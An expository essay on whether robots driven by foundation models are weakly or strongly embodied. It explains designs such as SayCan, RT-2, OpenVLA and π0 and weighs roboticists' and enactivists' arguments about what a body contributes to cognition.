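# Weak and Strong Embodiment in Robots Run by Foundation Models

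## How a language model comes to control a robot, and what weak and strong embodiment mean

Embodiment is the idea that an agent's body affects how the agent perceives, learns and thinks. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about it for decades, and in the 1980s and 1990s a group of roboticists built machines based on it. The debate has returned because many robots now run on foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers train on broad data, mostly text and images, and then adapt to many tasks. Such a network already encodes a great deal about cups, shelves and kitchens before anyone connects it to a robot arm. The arm may then change the system's cognition, or it may only be a peripheral, like a printer.

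Engineers apply the label "embodied AI" to almost any model that drives a machine, so the label does not settle this. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) rejects as reductionist the view that the field amounts to "simply installing large models onto robots", and emphasizes the loop between agent, body and surroundings. But a model can be installed in quite different ways, and the body's part in the loop depends on the design. Suppose a person tells a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf. Engineers have three main ways to turn that instruction into motor commands.

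### The model plans and other software moves the arm

The oldest of these designs leaves movement to routines that already work. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, drew up 551 skills for a wheeled robot with one arm in an office kitchen, each with a short label such as "pick up the can". Their system, SayCan, multiplies two probabilities for every skill on offer. A language model (PaLM, with 540 billion parameters) supplies the probability that the label is a sensible next step for the instruction. A value function, which the team trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success), supplies the probability that the skill would succeed from the robot's present situation:

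score of a skill = p(label | instruction) × p(success | situation, label)

In an invented example where the cup is out of view, the language model gives "pick up the cup" a score of 0.6 and "find a cup" 0.3, while the value functions give them 0.05 and 0.9. Multiplying the scores gives 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a cup. SayCan then adds that step to the prompt and scores every option again, repeating until "done" scores highest.

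Human raters judged the plan correct for 84% of 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, and the execution successful for 74%. Without the value functions, only 67% of the plans were correct. The drop was much larger for the eleven instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the scene, from 64% (seven correct plans) to 18% (two). Eleven is a small sample, but the larger drop makes sense because text alone can't show whether the cup is already in the gripper.

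None of this changed the language model. Ahn and colleagues also replaced PaLM with FLAN, a smaller model, while keeping the same robot and skills. The share of correct plans fell to 70%, but the rest of the system worked as before.

SayCan can shelve a cup only if somebody has already trained a suitable skill. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, loosened that restriction by having a language model write a program. They prompted OpenAI's Codex with a few worked examples, and it produced Python that calls ready-made functions for seeing and moving. Adapted to the cup, such a program might read:

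```
while not obj_in_gripper("cup"):
    robot.move_gripper_to("cup")
    robot.close_gripper()
x, y, z = get_pos("shelf")
robot.move_gripper(x, y, z + 0.05)
robot.open_gripper()
```

The loop at the top keeps checking whether the grasp has worked, so the robot can respond if the grasp fails, even though the language model does nothing more after writing the code. The code represents the robot's body only as a list of function names. Liang and colleagues note that one can substitute the control functions of a different robot.

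### Movements written as tokens

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the movement itself, without the menu of skills or the library of functions. The term comes from *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023). *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied AI* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2024) extends it to any model that turns vision and language into robot actions, but developers usually start with a vision-language model (VLM), which can already describe and reason about pictures, and train it further on robot data.

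RT-2 represents a robot's movements as text. Language models output tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary, one after another. Brohan and colleagues describe each movement of the end effector (here, the gripper) by seven quantities: displacement along three axes, rotation about three axes, and how far the gripper extends. To turn these quantities into tokens, they divide the range of each into 256 equal bins and represent each bin with a token. An eighth number at the start can signal that the task is finished.

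*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) gives an example of a whole command: 1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217. Decoding it requires the range of each quantity, which comes from the training data. If we assume, for round figures, that a single command can shift the gripper by at most 20 mm either way along an axis and turn it by at most 10 degrees either way, a position bin is 40/256, or about 0.16 mm, wide, and a rotation bin is about 0.08 degrees wide. If we use the middle of each bin, the command decodes as follows.

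| Number | Quantity | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | end-of-task signal | not a movement |
| 128 | displacement along x | +0.1 mm |
| 91 | displacement along y | −5.7 mm |
| 241 | displacement along z (up) | +17.7 mm |
| 5 | rotation about x | −9.6° |
| 101 | rotation about y | −2.1° |
| 127 | rotation about z | 0.0° |
| 217 | gripper | 85% of its range |

The hand rises by almost two centimetres, moves slightly to one side and tilts. Brohan and colleagues define the numbers in the command as displacements, so the same command lifts the hand from wherever it is, though Lee reads them as coordinates for the gripper to move to. The model then receives a new camera image and produces the next command. Lifting the cup 30 cm at this rate takes 17 commands. The largest RT-2 model, with 55 billion parameters, ran on remote computers at one to three commands a second, so the lift takes about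 six to seventeen seconds.

Seven quantities with 256 bins each allow 256⁷, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, different movements. The model picks one of 256 bins seven times in a row rather than choosing among all these movements at once, and language models routinely make choices of this kind. While the robot is running, Brohan and colleagues also block all tokens except those for the bins, so that the model cannot answer a request for a movement with a sentence.

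*OpenVLA* (2024) follows the same recipe with an open-source model that has 7 billion parameters, was trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes, and produces about six commands a second on a single graphics card. Its action tokens replace the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary of Llama 2, the language model at its core. RT-2's bins stretch from the smallest to the largest value in the data, so a single stray movement of 200 mm would widen the bins in the example above from 0.16 mm to about 0.86 mm. OpenVLA's bins cover only the span between the 1st and 99th percentiles, so rare outliers don't widen them.

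An anecdote that Lee retells shows what the pretraining adds. The RT-2 team put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although the robot data contained nothing about the singer. Brohan and colleagues say that the model's physical skills stay within the range of those in the robot data, so the model can use web knowledge to pick out the right cup and shelf, but not to reach in a way that no demonstration contained.

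### Chunks of movement, and movement without tokens

Issuing one command per look makes motion slow and jerky, so newer VLAs output a run of future commands, called a chunk, each time. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, explains why plain binning works poorly for chunks. The model must produce 350 tokens, one at a time, for a chunk of 50 commands with seven tokens each, and at high control rates neighbouring tokens are nearly identical. A method called FAST first compresses the chunk, much as image formats compress a photograph. It rewrites each quantity's course over time as a sum of slow and fast waves, drops most of the fast ones, and packs the rest into a much shorter string of tokens.

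The other remedy is to give up tokens for the movement itself. In π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, a smaller network called an action expert reads the VLM's internal states and generates the chunk as ordinary decimal numbers by flow matching. In training, the developers mix a demonstrated chunk A with random noise ε in varying proportions,

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε, with τ running from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstration),

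and the expert learns to predict the direction A − ε, which leads from the noise to the demonstration. At run time it starts from noise and follows its own predictions in a few steps. For a single quantity that starts at 0.5 and should end at −0.3, the direction is −0.8, and four quarter-steps pass through 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 on the way. This gets rid of the bins, and it also copes with choice. If a vase stands in front of the shelf, the cup can go round it on the left or on the right. A network that outputs a single best guess may land between the two, where the vase is, while a flow-based expert can end up on either side depending on the noise it started from.

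### A slow model paired with a fast one

A large model can respond too slowly to keep a cup from slipping out of a robot's grip. The third design therefore uses a slow model to interpret the instruction and a fast one to drive the motors. Ma and colleagues find this kind of hierarchy in most current robotic systems.

The systems differ in what passes between the two halves. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from Google DeepMind, a reasoning model acts as orchestrator and issues instructions that a VLA translates into low-level actions. For the cup, these might be "grasp the cup by the handle" and then "place it on the upper shelf". In *GR00T N1* (2025), Nvidia's model for humanoid robots, the VLM passes its internal outputs, rather than sentences, directly to a second network, which also receives the robot's own state and generates motor actions at a high rate. The VLM has 1.34 billion of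 the released model's 2.2 billion parameters. According to the survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), the slow part of Figure AI's Helix sends a single vector of numbers to the fast part.

Either kind of link can lose information. *Leap-VLA* (2026) criticises designs in which the fast model receives information from the slow model only through language or a fixed vector, because this limits what the slow model can pass on. The instruction "Place the cup on the upper shelf" leaves out the angle of the handle and how close the cup is to slipping, so the fast model has to work out both from its own inputs. A good plan also doesn't guarantee that the fast model will use it. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a study in which the executing half of such a system underused the plans it received.

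These designs overlap rather than each replacing the one before. The slow model in a pair does much the same job as SayCan's planner. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6-Astra can fill that role, reviewing the movements that a smaller VLA proposes before the robot carries them out.

### Three relations between a body and cognition

All three designs have a moving arm and a working camera, so asking whether the system has a body doesn't distinguish between them. A body can supply a cognitive process with its current inputs, it can have shaped the process earlier through training, or it can be part of the process, so that the process takes place partly in the body.

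In SayCan, the robot supplies the planner with information but doesn't change the language model. The camera image changes the value functions' estimates, which affect which skill the planner selects. Ahn and colleagues accurately describe the robot as the language model's "hands and eyes", since disconnecting it would leave PaLM unchanged. The skills are more closely tied to the robot because some were learned from demonstrations on the real machine and others from practice in a simulator of it. The planner and the whole machine may therefore differ in whether their embodiment is weak or strong.

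OpenVLA is an example of shaping. Training on robot data changed the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine what it outputs, and the changes remain when the arm is switched off. The training also changed the vision encoder, the part that turns an image into something the language model can use. Developers of vision-language models often leave the encoder unchanged during training because this tends to give better results, but the OpenVLA team found that retraining it was crucial for robot control. They suspect that the original encoder lacked the fine spatial detail that precise movement needs. Still, the training data came from many different robots, so it is not obvious that any particular body shaped the network.

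The standard example of a body that is part of the process contains no foundation model. Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, point to the passive walking machines that Tad McGeer described in 1990, which can walk down a gentle slope without a motor, sensor or controller. Gravity and the lengths and masses of the legs produce the gait, so the legs are part of the walking process. It is disputed whether the body is part of thinking in a similar way. A sceptic can accept that the legs are part of the walking but deny that this kind of walking is cognition.

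The relations can also overlap. An arm running OpenVLA supplies images to the network now, and if the training data included episodes from the same type of arm, that type also helped form the network.

### What "weak" and "strong" have meant

Authors have attached the words "weak" and "strong" to embodiment in at least three ways, and these do not line up.

In robotics around 2000, strong embodiment was the claim that robots could have minds similar to those of animals. Weak embodiment treated robots as tools for scientific exploration, for instance to test a theory of how an insect finds its way. A sceptic could deny that any existing robot was strongly embodied and still think weak embodiment worth pursuing. The distinction resembles John Searle's older one between strong AI, which would have a mind, and weak AI, which helps people study minds.

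Philosophers of mind have a separate debate about embodiment, which concerns human brains. Alvin Goldman counts cognition as embodied when it reuses brain representations whose original function is to represent one's own body, as when the systems that control the hand also help a person understand the word "grasp". Shaun Gallagher calls this a weak view because it places cognition inside the brain and leaves out the rest of the body. On a stronger view, anatomy, posture and movement contribute to cognition in their own right. Psychologists draw a similar distinction. *The strength of weak embodiment* (Tirado, Khatin-Zadeh and colleagues, 2018) defines the weak version as the claim that cognition requires some activation of the systems for sensing and moving, and the strong version as the claim that cognition cannot occur without it. These definitions are hard to tell apart, but the difference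 shows when the paper treats findings of an imperfect match between sensorimotor areas and higher cognition as a problem for the strong version only.

Hoffmann and Patni call robots run by foundation models "weakly embodied" because the behaviour resides in the large model, while the body does little more than connect sensors to motors. They support this with a checklist of what bodies can contribute to control and perception. They use "weak" as a criticism, whereas Tirado and colleagues use it for the version they consider worth defending. "The evidence favours weak embodiment" can therefore be good or bad news, depending on who wrote it.

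From here on, *weak embodiment* means a body that carries out a model's outputs and supplies its inputs but does not shape how the system thinks. *Strong embodiment* means a body that is part of the agent's cognition or has lastingly formed it. This usage is closest to Hoffmann and Patni's, but emphasises cognition rather than behaviour. The difference matters because a body can shape behaviour without shaping cognition. For example, a springy leg might take over much of the work of walking without changing the language model that chooses the destination.

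By this standard, SayCan's language model is weakly embodied, and few people would dispute that. OpenVLA is harder to classify. Robot training changed its weights, which looks like lasting formation. But a sceptic can reply that the network has only learned a new output vocabulary of 256 tokens that control motors, and that internally it still processes cups and shelves as it did before.

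## The roboticists' view: today's robots are weakly embodied because their bodies do little of the work

Roboticists in the tradition of Rodney Brooks and Rolf Pfeifer would side with the sceptic about OpenVLA, mainly because they think the arm contributes almost nothing to the robot's behaviour. Their objection has little to do with what happens inside the network. In their view, behaviour comes from a controller, a body and a world acting on one another, so a design that puts all the intelligence in the controller wastes the body.

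### Brooks and the world as its own model

Early AI robots worked in a sense-think-act cycle. They turned sensor readings into symbols in an internal model of the room, searched the model for a plan and carried the plan out. The same approach worked well for chess, where the program always has the exact position of every piece. But if somebody moves a cup while a robot is planning, the plan is based on an outdated model. Hoffmann and Patni call the difficulty of keeping the model up to date the frame problem. They recall Hans Moravec's Stanford Cart, a robot vehicle that stopped to compute for a long time before every movement.

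Brooks, who ran a robotics group at MIT, argued in a 1991 article that explicit models of the world get in the way of simple intelligence and that a robot does better to "use the world as its own model". A robot that can look at the wall again doesn't need to remember where the wall is. His alternative, the subsumption architecture of 1986, is a stack of layers that all run at once, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. The bottom layer might steer away from obstacles, the next might make the robot wander, and a third might head for distant places that look reachable. A higher layer can override a lower one, but the lower one doesn't need input from it to run, so the robot keeps avoiding obstacles even if all the higher layers fail.

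Brooks also wanted mobile robots to be the foundation of AI research in general. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to him, objects that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient for that purpose, because operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them cost less. This is a good objection to the wider claim, but not to the narrower one about robots, because a machine that has to shelve a cup has a body whether or not its designers make use of it.

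Hoffmann and Patni see robots run by foundation models as largely a return to sense-think-act. They grant that learned representations are more flexible than hand-written rules, and that a VLM can keep re-reading the scene, which eases the frame problem. But a large model is useful because of the world knowledge it contains. They think a robot that exploited direct interaction with its surroundings would essentially have to bypass the language model.

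### Work that a hand can do by itself

Hoffmann and Patni's checklist begins with Brooks's premise that behaviour arises in a closed loop, in which the robot's movements change what it senses and so affect its next movements. Valentino Braitenberg's two-wheeled vehicles are a simple example. If the left light sensor speeds up the right wheel and the right sensor speeds up the left wheel, the vehicle turns towards a lamp although nothing inside it represents a lamp. Hoffmann and Patni conclude that in the systems of 2022 to 2024, the behaviour is in the large model, which can plan a long task by itself and then has to be kept in sync with the world. This describes SayCan's planner well but fits RT-2 less well, because RT-2 receives a new image after every command and so closes a loop, though slowly.

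The next item is whether the body's shape and materials make control easier. The passive walker is the extreme case, but grasping is closer to the problem of the cup. *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2012) describes the Yokoi hand, which has 18 degrees of freedom, elastic tendons and soft fingertips. Its controller sends one command, "close", and the fingers settle around whatever is there. Another gripper is a bag of ground coffee. The robot presses the bag onto an object, the grains flow around it, and a pump removes the air so that the grains jam and hold the object. This gripper picks up steel springs and raw eggs without sensory feedback, though it failed with a thin disk. Both grippers work without advance information about the object's shape, whereas a conventional robot calculates its contact points before it grasps.

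On this view, robots run by large models are weakly embodied. Hoffmann and Patni say that arms with two-finger grippers have no rich dynamics to exploit, and that an action space made up of the gripper's position, orientation and opening leaves the model little room to use the body in interesting ways.

The complaint about the action space is weaker than it looks, because the Yokoi hand needs only a single "close" command, and one of RT-2's seven numbers controls how far the gripper opens or closes. Engineers could put such a hand on an arm run by a VLA, and the hand would adapt to the cup without further commands from the model. The robot would then score better on this item, but the hand, like a springy leg, would not necessarily change how the system thinks.

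Foundation models are also not the reason robots use two-finger grippers. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks traced the design to the mid-1960s and wrote that it is still the dominant form of robot hand. He said nobody had yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry.

### What the fly's eye does for the fly

Sensors can also take over work. A fly travelling in a straight line sees objects beside it sweep past quickly, while objects nearly ahead hardly move. For a point at sideways distance d from the flight path, the speed across the eye is

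ω = (v/d) sin²θ

where v is the fly's speed and θ is the angle between the point and the direction of flight. At 1 m/s and a distance of 1 m, the point moves at about 57 degrees per second when it is directly to the side, and at about 14 degrees per second when it is 30 degrees off the direction of flight.

The fly detects motion by comparing neighbouring facets of its eye. If the facets were 4 degrees apart everywhere, a point that took 0.07 seconds to pass from one facet to the next at the side would take 0.28 seconds near the front, so the circuits behind them would need different timing. If the front facets were 1 degree apart, both times would be 0.07 seconds and one kind of circuit would serve the whole eye. The housefly's facets are in fact closer together towards the front.

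In 1992, Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues built a robot on this principle that avoided obstacles with little computation, according to *Robots as Powerful Allies for the Study of Embodied Cognition* (2018). Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe a later robot, the Eyebot, which had sixteen light sensors in narrow tubes that motors could turn. Experiments with artificial evolution showed that a robot can keep a constant distance from an obstacle if its facets are denser in front, with no change to its neural controller.

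Hoffmann and Patni conclude that eyes designed for a particular task are incompatible with the foundation-model approach. Large vision networks take more or less standard colour photographs as input, and Hoffmann and Patni doubt that the networks' abilities would carry over to unevenly spaced sensors.

Brooks offers a reply to this objection, though he is critical of the approach. Human eyes see sharply only near the centre and dart about to compensate. He points out that a large convolutional network (a vision network that applies the same learned weights all over an image) doesn't need to do this, because it recognises things at high resolution everywhere. The fly's arrangement saves computation, but a robot with a powerful processor may not need the saving. For vision, then, the objection is mostly that these robots are inefficient.

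It is more serious for touch. Hoffmann and Pfeifer report on an artificial skin with silicone ridges over a single force sensor. An object sliding across the ridges produces pulses at a rate equal to its speed divided by the ridge spacing, so with ridges 4 mm apart, a cup slipping at 20 mm/s would produce five pulses a second. A flat skin failed to detect the sliding, and no network can recover a signal the sensor never produced.

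Brooks's case against training humanoid robots on video alone centres on touch. He describes a woman who took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it, and four times as long when her fingertips were anaesthetised. She still lit it, so sight and the remaining sensations can partly substitute for touch. More broadly, he argues that speech recognition and image labelling could rely on decades of engineering for capturing and transmitting sound and pictures, while nothing comparable exists for touch. Hoffmann and Patni add that touch data depends heavily on the particular hand and sensor, and that there is "no touch on the Internet". Any model pretrained mainly on web data has this gap, however good it is at vision.

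### Moving in order to perceive

A robot can also make a perceptual problem easier by moving. In 1997 experiments by Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, mobile robots could reliably tell large wooden cylinders from small ones only if they coordinated their movements with what they sensed. Hoffmann and Pfeifer found no place in the controller that stored the two categories. The difference was that the robot could grasp a small cylinder but not a large one.

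Another experiment measured the effect. A humanoid moved an orange ball along a fixed path with its arm while its head camera either tracked the ball or moved independently. Tracking made the centre of the image more predictable, which gives later processing more structure to work with.

According to Hoffmann and Patni, robots that use a pretrained model without further training seldom move to see better. Further training usually teaches the robot to imitate recordings of people operating it remotely. An operator may well tilt the camera to look behind a vase, and the robot can learn to do the same, but only if the two have similar views. It can't learn this from an operator who watches from across the room while the robot's camera is on its wrist. Hoffmann and Patni compare the robot to a kitten that is carried around and never walks.

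This criticism still holds up better than most. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes single-model VLAs in 2026 as running open-loop (without correcting for what happens) and without active perception. "Open-loop" is an overstatement for a model that observes again after every command or chunk of commands. The lack of active perception is more plausible, because a policy that imitates demonstrations isn't trained to move just to gather information unless the demonstrators did so. But this is a fault in the training, which a team could correct while keeping the pretrained model.

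### Many loops, and a brain too large for its body

The checklist's example of intelligence without a central coordinator comes from biology, where many processes run in parallel and the body links them. Hoffmann and Pfeifer explain how this works in a walking insect, where largely independent circuits control the legs. When one leg pushes the body forward, the joints of all the other legs on the ground bend or stretch at the same moment, and sensors in those joints detect the change. Information thus passes between the legs through the body and the ground, without a central controller. Engineers have used the same idea to control a six-legged robot.

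In the systems that Hoffmann and Patni reviewed, a single loop typically ran from the sensors through the model to the motors, at 3 to 10 cycles a second. They consider this too slow for real tasks and object that a single loop works on only one time scale.

Newer designs have largely answered the complaint that there is only one loop. Systems that pair a slow model with a fast one, such as GR00T N1, have at least two time scales. Older models also had faster loops below them. *Physical AI* describes an execution layer that uses feedback to turn a policy's outputs into motor commands, and even SayCan's planner used skills that reacted to the camera. Hoffmann and Patni could correctly reply that these loops are conventional control engineering and that the body still does nothing to coordinate them, but that is a different complaint.

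The last item, ecological balance, means that the complexity of an agent's senses, motors and brain should match, and that its brain, body and surroundings should divide the work sensibly. Hoffmann and Patni find "a gigantic brain" attached to a simple body, and they consider the imbalance worst in the action representation. RT-2, for instance, uses billions of parameters to choose seven numbers at a time.

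The disproportion is striking, but it's hard to say what the right proportion would be, because the checklist gives no way to measure complexity. Much of the network is there to understand instructions. Finding Taylor Swift among three photographs takes knowledge that a better gripper couldn't supply. If understanding requests is part of the task, a large network and a simple arm may be better matched than they look.

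### Why one model can run many bodies

Laboratories have pooled their data to train one model for many robots, even though different bodies ought to need different brains if bodies shape thinking. The Open X-Embodiment collection contains 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot, converted to a common format. Another team trained a single policy that controls robot arms, quadcopters, four-legged robots and wheeled robots.

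Hoffmann and Patni answer that such models hardly deal with bodies at all. An abstraction layer reduces every arm to the coordinates of its gripper, and every mobile robot to the coordinates of its centre of mass. If the model outputs a command to move a gripper 5 cm to the left, other software works out how far each joint must turn, and the answer differs between an arm with six joints and an arm with seven. The seven-joint arm can usually hold its gripper in the same place with its elbow in many different positions. The command specifies neither the joint angles nor the elbow's position. Hoffmann (2025), in *The body is not there to compute*, credits this kind of spare freedom with making animals versatile and robust, so the layer hides from the model something that the tradition values highly.

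The explanation is plausible, but Hoffmann and Patni did not test it. Testing it would require training the same model twice on the same robots, once with gripper coordinates and once with joint commands, and checking whether the benefit of pooling disappears with joint commands.

The layer also hides only some of the differences between bodies. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) note in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* that the same displacement of the end effector can produce different physical behaviour on two robots, because different grippers make contact with the object differently. Changing the number of fingers, for example, can change which grasp will lift a cup. Engineers therefore have to account for the body's effects separately on each new robot.

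The abstraction layer leads Hoffmann and Patni to predict that the more a model represents the differences between robots' bodies, the less each robot will gain from sharing the model. Robot data is already scarce compared with text, and each new kind of body brings its own camera views, sensors and commands, so the data from any two robots has less in common. They see only two partial solutions, which are to hide the differences behind an abstraction layer or to standardise the robots.

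Domae and colleagues treat standardising as a reasonable engineering choice, since many robots with the same body make it easier to train a large policy for that body. But they also describe methods, not covered by Hoffmann and Patni's two workarounds, that give the model information about the robot's joints and geometry so that it can account for differences between bodies. If this works on a large scale, a model could learn from a varied collection of robots how their bodies differ, and variety would no longer be only a drawback. Domae and colleagues caution that nobody has established which data or representations to scale up for this purpose. Hoffmann and Patni cite one controller that runs very different bodies as a sign that progress is possible in movement.

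The predicted trade-off should also be milder for some kinds of knowledge than for others. For example, any robot can use the knowledge that the object beside the sink is a cup, but a robot with two metal fingers can't use knowledge of how hard to press a gripper made from a bag of coffee grounds onto that cup.

### Which charges would outlast better robots

Several of the roboticists' criticisms concern design choices that engineers could change. Using a foundation model doesn't require control at 3 to 10 Hz, a single control loop, coarse action bins or two-finger grippers, and some newer models have already dropped the slow loop or the bins.

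Pooling data from many sources requires a shared format, and whatever is peculiar to one body then either drops out or becomes a rare case among the rest. The format could be much richer than gripper coordinates, so how much would be lost is an open question, but some pressure against body-specific detail would remain with any hardware.

Hoffmann and Patni go too far when they also count passive data collection among the fundamental limits. The objection applies to foundation models trained only by imitation, but a team can start from a pretrained model and then let the robot practise. Their remedy is reinforcement learning in a single kind of body, often in simulation, so that the robot can try movements and discover what its body makes easy. Hoffmann recommended this again in his later commentary, where he called the treatment of the body in VLAs "very shallow".

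The tradition's own weakness is that its best machines do very little. Hoffmann and Pfeifer admit that their robots' discrimination tasks were limited in complexity, that critics "rightly raise the question of scalability", and that fine manipulation may need more sophisticated control. Their case studies don't extend to planning or language, and none of the robots in them could act on a spoken request to put the cup on the shelf. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is sympathetic to body-based design but says that the approach remains peripheral in mainstream robotics.

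The engineering advice is more convincing than the wholesale rejection. *Physical AI*, a mainstream survey, notes that some apparent failures of learning may be easier to fix in the robot's body, sensors or controller. Its example is gripping a wet cup, which depends on more than the policy. Hoffmann and Patni sketch a compromise in which the large model sends simple commands, such as a speed and a direction, to low-level controllers that handle the rest, roughly as a brain works with a spinal cord.

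### Robots that learn through their own bodies

*Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society*, a 2025 review in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, cites Hoffmann and Patni's doubts but recommends something different. It contrasts two ways of producing collaborative robots. Manufacturers can build one standard template around foundation models and adjust each copy during setup, or they can build "baby" robots with a minimal set of abilities that then learn by acting and by being with people.

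The argument depends on how a robot gets its knowledge. A model trained on other people's text, videos and demonstrations has what the review calls third-person knowledge, and mostly learns correlations. A robot that pushes a cup and watches it fall can connect its own action with the result. According to the review, children can cope with unfamiliar situations because they understand causes in this way, whereas a robot arm trained on demonstrations may fail when somebody changes the tablecloth. The baby robot could still consult a language model, much as a person consults an encyclopedia, and store what it learns alongside its own experience. The review calls the reverse, fitting personal experience into a large impersonal model, "unnatural and impractical".

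That last claim matters most for foundation models, but the review gives little evidence for it. The tablecloth example, from a 2024 talk, shows that some imitation-trained robots are brittle, but not that practice on a real body couldn't repair a pretrained model. The rival programme is also far from finished, since the group behind the review has worked on its components for more than a decade and says it still lacks a framework to integrate them.

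Some robots would also get different results under the review and the checklist. A baby robot with a stiff arm and a two-finger gripper would do badly on Hoffmann and Patni's test of whether the body eases control, even though everything it knows could have come from years of its own experience. An arm with a coffee-bag gripper, run by an unchanged language model, would do better on that test because the gripper does much of the grasping, but the model would have learned nothing from the body.

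## The enactive view: only a self-maintaining body shapes a mind

Enactivism is a school of cognitive science that began with *The Embodied Mind*, a 1991 book by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. Its most demanding branch holds that a body shapes a mind only if the agent must maintain that body through its own activity, because otherwise nothing in the world can matter to the agent. On this view, neither the baby robot nor the arm with the coffee-bag gripper is strongly embodied, because neither has to do anything to stay in existence, and so dropping the cup doesn't matter to it.

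### A bacterium and its sugar

Many bacteria swim towards sugar. Thompson (2011) points out that sucrose is food only in relation to an organism that lives on it, and that for such an organism more of it is better than less. Enactivists explain this relation with the concept of autopoiesis, or self-production, which Varela and Humberto Maturana introduced in the 1970s. An autopoietic system continually makes the components that carry out its processes and separate it from its surroundings. In a cell, the membrane keeps the catalysts from drifting away so the metabolism can run, and the metabolism makes the parts that repair the membrane.

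*The Enactive Approach* (Di Paolo and Thompson, 2012) describes how an observer could test for this kind of organisation. The observer interferes with one process at a time and watches the others. Changing a thermostat's setting alters the room's temperature, but unplugging the air conditioner ends temperature regulation, so the air conditioner enables the regulation. The observer draws an arrow from each process to every process that stops without it. A group of processes is *operationally closed* if each has an arrow from another member and an arrow to another member. The membrane and the metabolism form such a group. The sun enables a plant's photosynthesis, but it lies outside the plant's network because no arrow runs back to it.

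Closure alone is too easy to achieve. Even neighbouring squares in a cellular automaton, a grid that a computer updates by simple rules, can hold one another in a stable state. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore add *precariousness*, the condition that each process in the network would stop or run down without the network, whatever outside support remained. A cell membrane falls apart once the metabolism stops, but a robot's gripper stays intact when its policy stops running.

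A precarious system could still drift passively until it died. Thompson and Di Paolo both also require *adaptivity*, meaning that the system registers whether its condition is getting better or worse and responds accordingly. Suppose a bacterium has ten units of energy left and dies when it has none. If it loses two units a minute, it has five minutes to live, and if it gains one unit a minute, it is safe. A merely robust cell behaves the same way in both cases, but an adaptive cell changes how it swims when it is losing energy, before the store is empty.

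An agent engages in *sense-making* when it regulates its states and interactions according to how they affect its own survival. Di Paolo and Thompson hold that sense-making is the most general form of cognition and that abstract problem solving presupposes it.

Di Paolo and Thompson cite evidence that the way bacteria follow chemical gradients often depends on their metabolism. Researchers had assumed for decades that the two worked independently, which would make a bacterium much like one of Braitenberg's vehicles. But in some species, a chemical that stimulates the sensors just as an attractant does won't attract the cell if the cell can't metabolise it. Blocking the metabolism of one attractant stops the bacteria from swimming towards it, but not towards other attractants. In 2010 Matthew Egbert and colleagues reproduced several such findings in a computer model where metabolism modulates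 movement. The model bacteria also stopped seeking food when they had plenty.

This is good evidence that metabolism and behaviour are linked in these species. But where the old assumption holds, a living cell follows the gradient whether or not it needs the sugar, so being alive doesn't guarantee that an organism's current needs guide its behaviour.

### Why a torpedo has no goals of its own

The step from bacteria to minds draws heavily on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who distinguished organisms from machines such as a target-seeking torpedo. The torpedo steers using feedback from its sensors, and an observer would naturally say that it is trying to hit a ship. Jonas argued that a feedback mechanism exists whether it is running or at rest, while an organism exists only as long as it keeps going. Events can therefore be good or bad for the organism regardless of what any observer wants.

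Froese and Ziemke apply the argument to robots in *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009). A robot with a flat battery is still the same robot. Its designer determined what it is by arranging its parts, and also gave it its goals. By contrast, an organism that can tell whether its existence is becoming more or less secure has a point of view from which sugar or poison matters.

Di Paolo and Thompson conclude that the body is part of cognition and not merely a cause of it. They define cognition as sense-making, and sense-making as something that only a self-maintaining body does, so the conclusion follows directly. A critic who rejects the definition of cognition can accept everything they say about bacteria and still reject the conclusion. Froese and Ziemke acknowledge that grounding meaning in metabolism isn't logically necessary, and ask readers to judge the claim by how coherent a theory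 it supports.

Enactivists did not always require a self-maintaining body. *The Embodied Mind* described Brooks's robots as an example of a "fully enactive approach to AI". Froese and Ziemke note that many researchers would no longer describe them that way, because those robots neither produce themselves nor regulate their own survival. Varela had worked on autopoiesis long before the book appeared in 1991, but the book largely left the biology out. Later work by Thompson, Di Paolo and others made it central.

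### Mechanistic and phenomenal embodiment

In 2001 Noel Sharkey and Tom Ziemke distinguished two meanings of embodiment in robots. *Mechanistic and Phenomenal Embodiment* (Baxter, 2007) summarises their argument. Under *mechanistic* embodiment, cognition is just the control system of a machine that senses and acts. Grey Walter's electronic tortoises, built in the 1950s, are an example. They approached or avoided light depending on their battery level. *Phenomenal* embodiment is the embodiment of a subjective world, and cognition in this sense is a process of a living body. The idea goes back to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each animal lives in its own *Umwelt*, the world as it appears through that animal's ways of perceiving and acting.

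Sharkey and Ziemke argued that robots lack phenomenal embodiment because they don't have living bodies. Engineers assemble a robot from finished parts, whereas an animal grows outwards from a single cell that is already a working whole. An organism also maintains its own organisation while replacing the material it is made of, whereas a thermostat only keeps one variable constant.

They also doubted that mechanistic embodiment could give a robot a mind. They compared such a robot to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to unintended cues from people who knew the answer. Someone who watches a robot turn towards a lamp may likewise say it likes light, although the liking exists only in the observer's description.

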